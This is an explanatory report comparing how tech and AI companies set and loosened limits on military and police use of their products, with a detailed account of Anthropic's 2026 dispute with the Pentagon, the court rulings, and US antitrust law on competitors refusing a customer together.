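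More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from a Pentagon contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. At least a dozen resigned. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI Principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Later that year Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles, although it also lacked some of the security certifications the work required.

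Only Google's employees could enforce the limit, and they were able to in 2018 because the contract was small and the company feared losing scarce engineers. The principles had never ruled out all military work, and later contracts were larger. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. The next year Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. When staff protested against the Israeli contract in 2024, Google dismissed more than 50 of them.

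On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security. No customer is known to have asked for the change. Competition for defence business is the best explanation, since OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their bans on military use, and five months later the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The new administration, which was friendlier to military AI and had taken office two weeks earlier, probably also contributed.

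### OpenAI and Meta open their models to the military

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that defend against drones, and in June 2025 it signed its own Pentagon contract for up to $200 million.

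Customer demand explains this change better than competition does. OpenAI moved before its main rivals, and it already had a government project that the old wording seemed to forbid. OpenAI made the change quietly, and nobody outside the company could enforce the earlier version. The new wording kept the ban on weapons, which outsiders would still recognise as a limit, but left room for argument over whether software that helps to shoot down a drone is part of a weapon.

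Meta kept its general ban on military use of its Llama models but made an exemption in November 2024, allowing government agencies and their contractors in the US and four close allies to use Llama for national security. In 2025 it extended the permission to more allied countries, NATO and European Union institutions. Meta could do little to enforce the ban because anyone could download and run the model's published weights. Days before the exemption, the press had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on Llama. The ban therefore restrained mainly customers who respected Meta's terms, including the US government. Politics best explains the exemption, since Meta presented it as a patriotic duty.

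The four leading US developers with limits on military use all loosened them between January 2024 and February 2025. In June 2024 Anthropic began allowing selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The order of these changes fits the economic models, in which each supplier that loosens its limits leaves the others with less reason to keep theirs. But the companies may also have been responding separately to the same growing market and political change, and four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

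### Police face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition service for a year, to give Congress time to pass a law. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

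The police had little leverage over IBM, Microsoft or Amazon. IBM's face recognition business was small, Amazon had only a few police customers, and Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to US police departments. The year before, Microsoft had disclosed that it had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The companies were reacting to public anger and to criticism that the technology made more mistakes on darker faces, so politics explains their limits on selling it to police better than customers or competitors do.

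Congress never passed the law, so Microsoft's condition for resuming sales was never met. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft told customers of its cloud service for OpenAI's models not to use the service for face recognition by US police. Amazon and Microsoft ran these services on their own computers, so they could at least cut off a customer who broke the rules.

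The wording of the companies' limits mattered when customers made new requests. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, which included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM told critics that the system was not general-purpose software and that the company still opposed mass surveillance. In early 2024 a US Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing its moratorium, which it said covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Customer demand best explains IBM's return to face matching, while the FBI project shows that Amazon's limit left room for a customer outside its exact terms.

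Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC had not adopted any of these limits and continued to sell to the police.

### Axon and its ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that large US police forces wear. Police departments are its main customers, so it depends on them far more than IBM or Microsoft does. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in policing, technology and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose at the time.

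Axon's AI ethics board could advise, publish its views and resign, but it could not block a product. In 2022 it voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the public embarrassment led Axon to pause the project. Their departure also left the board with few members who could resign in protest at a later decision.

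In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared the faces of people near an officer with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Smith described the test as early research, not a product launch, and Axon argued that the technology had improved since 2019. The company had only promised to wait, so it broke no clear commitment. The board's former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, objected that Axon had gone ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny.

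Customer demand is the most likely reason for the change. Competition is a weaker explanation, because Motorola Solutions, Axon's main rival in body cameras, said it could offer the same feature but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively.

### How the limits compare

| Limit | Who could act on a breach | What became of it | Best explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's bar on weapons and some surveillance, 2018 | Its own staff | Removed in 2025 | Competition, helped by politics |
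| OpenAI's ban on military use | OpenAI alone | Narrowed to weapons in 2024 | Customer demand |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Meta, with little practical control | Exemption for US agencies and allies from 2024 | Politics |
| IBM's withdrawal from face recognition, 2020 | IBM alone | Home Office contract in 2023 | Customer demand |
| Amazon's police moratorium, 2020 | Amazon, which ran the service | Still in place in 2024, with gaps | No clear change |
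| Microsoft's refusal to sell to US police, 2020 | Microsoft, which ran the service | Still in place in 2024, and extended | No relaxation |
| Axon's delay on body cameras, 2019 | An ethics board that could only advise | Police trial in 2025 | Customer demand |

The two limits that lasted best were set by companies that sold little to the police and could cut off access themselves. Google's limit lasted nearly seven years, for as long as the military business it ruled out was small compared with the rest of the company. Staff protest stopped one contract worth less than $10 million, but not later ones worth hundreds of times as much.

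Promises tied to a date or a condition also held up differently. Axon qualified its promise with "at the time," so it could decide for itself when that time had passed. Microsoft's refusal was to last until there was a federal law, which the company could not pass itself and its police customers could not easily bring about. That refusal outlasted the public anger that had prompted it.

In all these cases the customer could offer money or take its business elsewhere, but no customer is known to have threatened the supplier's other business. The companies that loosened their limits did so without such a threat.

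## The Pentagon dispute of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its last two limits on the military's use of Claude. He threatened to cut the company off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other federal agency if it refused. The earlier cases had involved no threat of this kind. Anthropic kept both limits. The government then punished the company, and the Pentagon signed agreements with its rivals.

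### From a contract to an ultimatum

The undisputed facts appear in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's rules for military users were much looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

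In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons, so the limits it defended in 2026 were a small part of its original policy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary handling the talks, Emil Michael, exchanged draft clauses from December to early March. Their emails stayed polite even as the argument became public. On 9 January Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" terms. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

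At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

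Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

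Federal agencies began to comply the same day. The State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

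### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon made two arguments, one about authority and one about reliability. On authority, Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the officials who give the orders. Anthropic, by contrast, can rewrite its policy when it likes. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to check their plans against each product's private rules.

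Michael argued that the military cannot depend on a tool whose maker might interfere with it. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also warned that a model is a "black box" in which a hostile supplier could hide biases.

Michael pointed to two events. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The government's lawyers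 also noted that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

Joel Thayer, a think-tank lawyer who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Thayer objects to a supplier becoming critical to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

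Little evidence supported the reliability argument. Anthropic supplied finished models, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see the department's requests, change the model or shut it off. The government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation its executive had asked about.

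The argument about authority does not depend on those facts. A customer may reasonably refuse to buy a product on terms it dislikes, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company objected to the penalties beyond losing the work.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on 27 February, Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. More reliable models could remove that objection.

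Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance because it would violate fundamental rights, and better models would make this worse. Amodei told Michael that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysts once had time to study only a few people this way, but a model could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone, and each step might still be legal. An "any lawful use" term would therefore allow the kind of surveillance that worried the company most.

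Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions. The two limits covered broad categories of use, and the company said that, as far as it knew, they had never affected a government mission.

Much of the dispute depends on whether such a limit amounts to a veto. Under a written ban on a category of use, the customer knows in advance what it cannot do, as with a truck warranty that excludes racing, whereas a veto lets the supplier decide case by case. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic blurred this difference when it offered exceptions by telephone, because a commander who needed one would have to wait for a private company's answer.

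Anthropic's limits also had weaknesses. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so the two sides would probably have disagreed about borderline cases. As Tillipman and Rosen argued, a private contract is also a poor substitute for legislation on such questions. And because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it could not detect a breach. In principle, the Pentagon could have signed the contract and secretly ignored the limits. It fought over the wording instead, which suggests that it expected the contract to constrain it or wanted to stop other suppliers from setting similar limits.

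### What the other suppliers accepted

A few days before the deadline, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems, and published no exceptions. OpenAI signed on the evening of 27 February and soon published extracts from its contract, which let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the agreement protected its own red lines, which included the two that Anthropic had defended.

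The published clause on weapons bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, a Pentagon directive from 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The clause therefore adds little to rules that already bound the department, except that OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach of contract. OpenAI argued that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit, but the published wording does not make this clear.

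The original surveillance clause had the same problem, since it mostly listed laws that the department already had to obey. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". The ban also covers deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This goes further than existing law, which allows agencies to buy such data. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without another contract amendment.

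The amended clause still has gaps. The word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that collects Americans' data as a by-product of watching foreigners. The clause also opens with a statement that it is consistent with existing laws, which a government lawyer could use to argue that it forbids nothing those laws permit. The pledge about intelligence agencies lasts only until both sides agree in writing to change it.

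Google followed in April. According to The Information, a technology news site, its agreement covers classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the exception for human oversight could cover most planned uses. Google also reportedly accepted that it had no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

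| Supplier | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, which the Pentagon rejected | All lawful uses except two | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, first version | All lawful purposes | Limits in existing law | Limits in existing law and Pentagon policy |
| OpenAI, amended version | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
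| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Should not happen without human oversight | Should not happen without human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful use | No published limit | No published limit |

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Some of them mainly sell chips or computing power, so not all of them are substitutes for Claude. The announcement did not include the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight negotiated exceptions, or how the Pentagon defines the limits it accepted from OpenAI.

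OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve engineers with security clearance. Anthropic's contract had stronger wording, but the company could neither monitor nor block what the military did. If Tillipman is right that enforcement depends on the supplier's technical controls, OpenAI's weaker promise could prevent more military uses in practice, but only if OpenAI used those controls against a customer that had just punished Anthropic.

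Michael's complaint that a supplier could interfere with operations also applies to OpenAI, perhaps more strongly, because OpenAI's safety software runs while the military is using the model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which had agreed to its general terms, so its objection to Anthropic seems to have had more to do with the terms, or with trust, than with the technology.

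### The California ruling

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. The first law, section 3252 of the US military code, dates from 2010 and lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition of risk, and only the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., can review a decision made under it. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

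In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she set aside the designation under the 2010 law, along with Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the agencies' orders to stop using Claude. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden, hostile acts, so she thought it did not apply to a company that openly argues over contract terms, however stubbornly.

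She also found that the government had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. The department's rules required its intelligence chief to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

In the most far-reaching part of the ruling, Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The same two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. The record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.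 Lin added that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat, and was later discussing sensitive work involving its new Mythos model.

The government's lawyers had already abandoned much of what Hegseth announced. They conceded that no law allowed him to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they also assured the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using it as a tool to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

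### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box".

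Those two judges formed the majority on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

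Anthropic replied that it had no switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. It also held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", the word refers to deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, and that Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

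| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
| Who can be a risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice make the action unlawful? | Yes | No, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
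| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

The different laws explain only part of this. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition. But the courts disagreed about the government's reasons, though they relied on largely the same events. The D.C. majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Lin found that Anthropic's contract position alone would not have led to the punishment. She noted that, by the government's own account, it would still have worried about tampering if Anthropic had accepted the terms on 27 February.

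This disagreement matters to companies considering a use restriction. If Lin is right, a supplier that refuses a government request may lose the contract, but the government is not allowed to punish it for explaining its refusal in public. On the majority's reading, the refusal itself can justify excluding the supplier from military work, including work for other companies. The same reasoning could apply to any AI company that trains its models to decline certain requests, because such training also shapes how the product works.

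The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

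On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the government, but three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

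### What refusing cost Anthropic

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its maximum value of $200 million, spread evenly over two years, was $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, soon after it signed, and $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. As a share of quarterly revenue, the contract's maximum value therefore fell from about 1.8 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic refused, so the contract was then worth about half of 1 per cent.

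Anthropic told the California court that the threatened penalties, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the value of the whole contract. Anthropic was asking the court for protection and had reason to choose a high figure, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

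Within weeks, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. A partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began reviewing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it.

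The court order of 26 March limited the harm. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion article, notes that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to government partners. News reports soon described the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA as using it.

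Anthropic's revenue growth shows that a business of its size could survive losing the Pentagon as a direct customer. It does not show that refusing cost the company nothing, because revenue might have grown even faster without the designation, and the order blocked many of the penalties before they could take effect.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

Enforcement does not explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. No auditor, regulator or industry body would have penalised it for accepting them, and it could have rewritten its usage policy, as OpenAI did in 2024. Only the Pentagon had the power to punish Anthropic, and it did so because the company kept its limits.

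But the law reduced the expected cost of refusing. On the day Hegseth announced the ban on commercial dealings, Anthropic said that he had no authority to impose it and that the company would sue. Suppose Anthropic expected the full penalties to cost $3 billion but thought there was only a one-in-three chance that courts would uphold them. Its expected loss would then have been $1 billion. For a supplier in a country with weaker courts, or one that could not afford months of litigation, the expected loss would have been closer to the full $3 billion.

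Anthropic had no coalition. It alone held both limits as contract terms, and Hegseth told the company that he had other suppliers. But at first those suppliers were not perfect substitutes. He had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, his department gave itself six months to replace it, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. In the antibiotics study, sellers could resist large buyers when those buyers had no alternative product. Anthropic was partly in that position in February, and much less so by May.

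Anthropic had an unusually large reputational stake in keeping its limits. It had presented itself as the careful AI developer, and it told the court that giving up these limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Many of its staff had presumably joined for that reason. Refusing also brought it new users, although some business customers called in alarm and valued it less for standing firm. The public was also watching the two use restrictions, which were easier to describe than the promise to pause development that Anthropic dropped that week.

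Anthropic depended little on the contract itself, but much more on the contractors and agencies that the government tried to turn away from it. Citi had faced the same difference in dependence when it resisted Texas and later dropped its gun policy under federal pressure. Anthropic did not give in to federal pressure, but a court suspended the worst of it within a month.

Politics makes the case harder to generalise. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei, in a leaked internal memorandum, blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support the President. A supplier on better terms with the administration might have won the same two exceptions quietly, or lost only its contract. But a company that expects government hostility whatever it does has less to gain by conceding. The dispute cannot show which effect was stronger.

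Growth matters just as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, so it could expect new customers to replace those it lost. Smith & Wesson could not expect this because its sales were already shrinking. An AI company with flat sales and large debts might have accepted the Pentagon's terms for financial reasons, however strongly it believed in its limits.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a government that threatens it with losses many times larger than the contract, but not how often others would do so. The other three large developers that negotiated with the Pentagon accepted its general terms. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits in February, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

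## Whether competitors may lawfully refuse a customer together

OpenAI, Google and xAI could each have insisted on Anthropic's two limits without breaking US antitrust law, provided each company decided alone. Agreeing among themselves to insist on those limits would have been much riskier legally, because competitors would have been promising one another not to supply a customer. The Google and OpenAI employees who urged their leaders to stand together against the Pentagon were asking for something close to such an agreement.

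### How the law treats agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because almost any contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints since 1911.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them once someone proves that they exist. Competitors who fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers cannot defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. Some group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, are also illegal *per se*. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally reserved this treatment for boycotters that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete.

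Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing what customers can buy. The companies can answer by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff still wins if the companies could have achieved that benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

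Losing is expensive. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and so can the federal government when it is the injured buyer.

### The engineers who would not quote a price

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price before a client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, every member had to try to talk the client out of it and, if that failed, withdraw.

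The Justice Department sued. The society argued that without its rule, clients would pick the lowest bid, engineers would skimp on design, and the public would end up with dangerous buildings and bridges.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether competitive bidding would endanger public safety, as the society predicted. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition. A defendant cannot argue that competition itself is harmful in its trade, because Congress settled that question in the Sherman Act. Stevens added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

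The ruling has limits. It concerned a broad rule that covered both simple and complex projects and both expert and inexperienced clients, and Stevens accepted that some ethical rules can help competition. But the Court still relied on the case in 2021, when it refused to give college sports special treatment for serving social aims and told those who disagreed to take their case to Congress.

### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

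The government was the customer in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. In September 1983 most of them stopped taking new cases and said they would not resume until the city paid more. Within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35 an hour.

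The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled the boycott illegal, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court assumed that the old rates had been too low and that the increase had given poor defendants better lawyers. It still condemned the boycott outright because the lawyers had agreed on a price and withheld their services until they got it.

The lawyers had argued that they were petitioning the government. Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals, but the Court held that this freedom did not cover a refusal to work until the law changed. The lawyers also compared themselves with the Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. In 1982 the Court had held that the First Amendment protected that boycott. The Court distinguished the earlier case because the residents had sought equal rights, while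 the lawyers had sought more money for themselves.

### A refusal with no price demand

Suppose that every company able to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks agreed not to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Several facts would separate this agreement from the lawyers' boycott:

- The companies would not be asking for a higher price, and they would lose sales by refusing.
- They would still compete for all the Pentagon's other work, on price and on quality.
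- The Pentagon could still buy every product, but not for that purpose.

These facts make a court less likely to condemn the refusal outright. They also make the companies more like the Mississippi boycotters, although those were shoppers and citizens, not competing sellers. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects competitors who jointly refuse a sale on principle and gain nothing from it.

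However, an agreement can be illegal without a price demand. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted the X-rays to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said that insurers who saw only the X-rays might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court did not treat the agreement as automatically illegal, but found it illegal under the rule of reason because the dentists had jointly denied their customers something that competition might otherwise have provided. Their argument about patients' health failed for much the same reason as the engineers' argument about bridges.

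The AI companies would face the same difficulty. The government could easily show harm to competition, because it could no longer buy what it wanted at any price. The companies would then have to show a benefit to competition, and preventing surveillance would not count. They could argue that a common limit makes people trust AI products and buy more of them. The government would reply that each company can earn that trust by publishing its own limit.

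The companies' natural answer is that no supplier will keep such a limit unless its rivals do too. In economic models of shared pledges, this is why a coalition helps, but in court it amounts to arguing that competition produces a bad result, and the engineers lost with that argument.

A coalition also becomes more vulnerable in court as it becomes more effective. A joint refusal by a few suppliers does little harm to competition because the customer still has substitutes, but a refusal by all of them gives the government a strong case.

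### What companies can do without an agreement

A company can normally refuse a customer for its own reasons, and several companies can refuse the same customer at about the same time. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege not only similar behaviour but also something that suggests an agreement, such as private talks between the companies or conduct that makes sense only if the others had promised to do the same. OpenAI could therefore have read Anthropic's published limits and adopted them word for word. The same decision would have been legally risky if the two chief executives had settled the wording by telephone. An offer to hold firm if the others did would also have been risky, because the FTC can treat even a rejected invitation to collude as illegal.

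Companies can also lobby together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could jointly ask Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' location records without a warrant, but under the lawyers' case they could not jointly withhold their models until Congress agreed.

A third route is for standards bodies to publish definitions and tests, such as what counts as human control over a weapon, and leave each company to decide whether to follow them. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Joint testing and sharing information about dangerous flaws are easier to defend than a joint refusal, because they take nothing away from customers.

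A law that binds every supplier, such as the European Union's export licensing rules for execution drugs, avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys it has made no agreement with its rivals. US officials can also approve voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which protects the participants from antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But an administration is unlikely to approve an agreement to refuse its own defence department.

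### The September 2026 lawsuit

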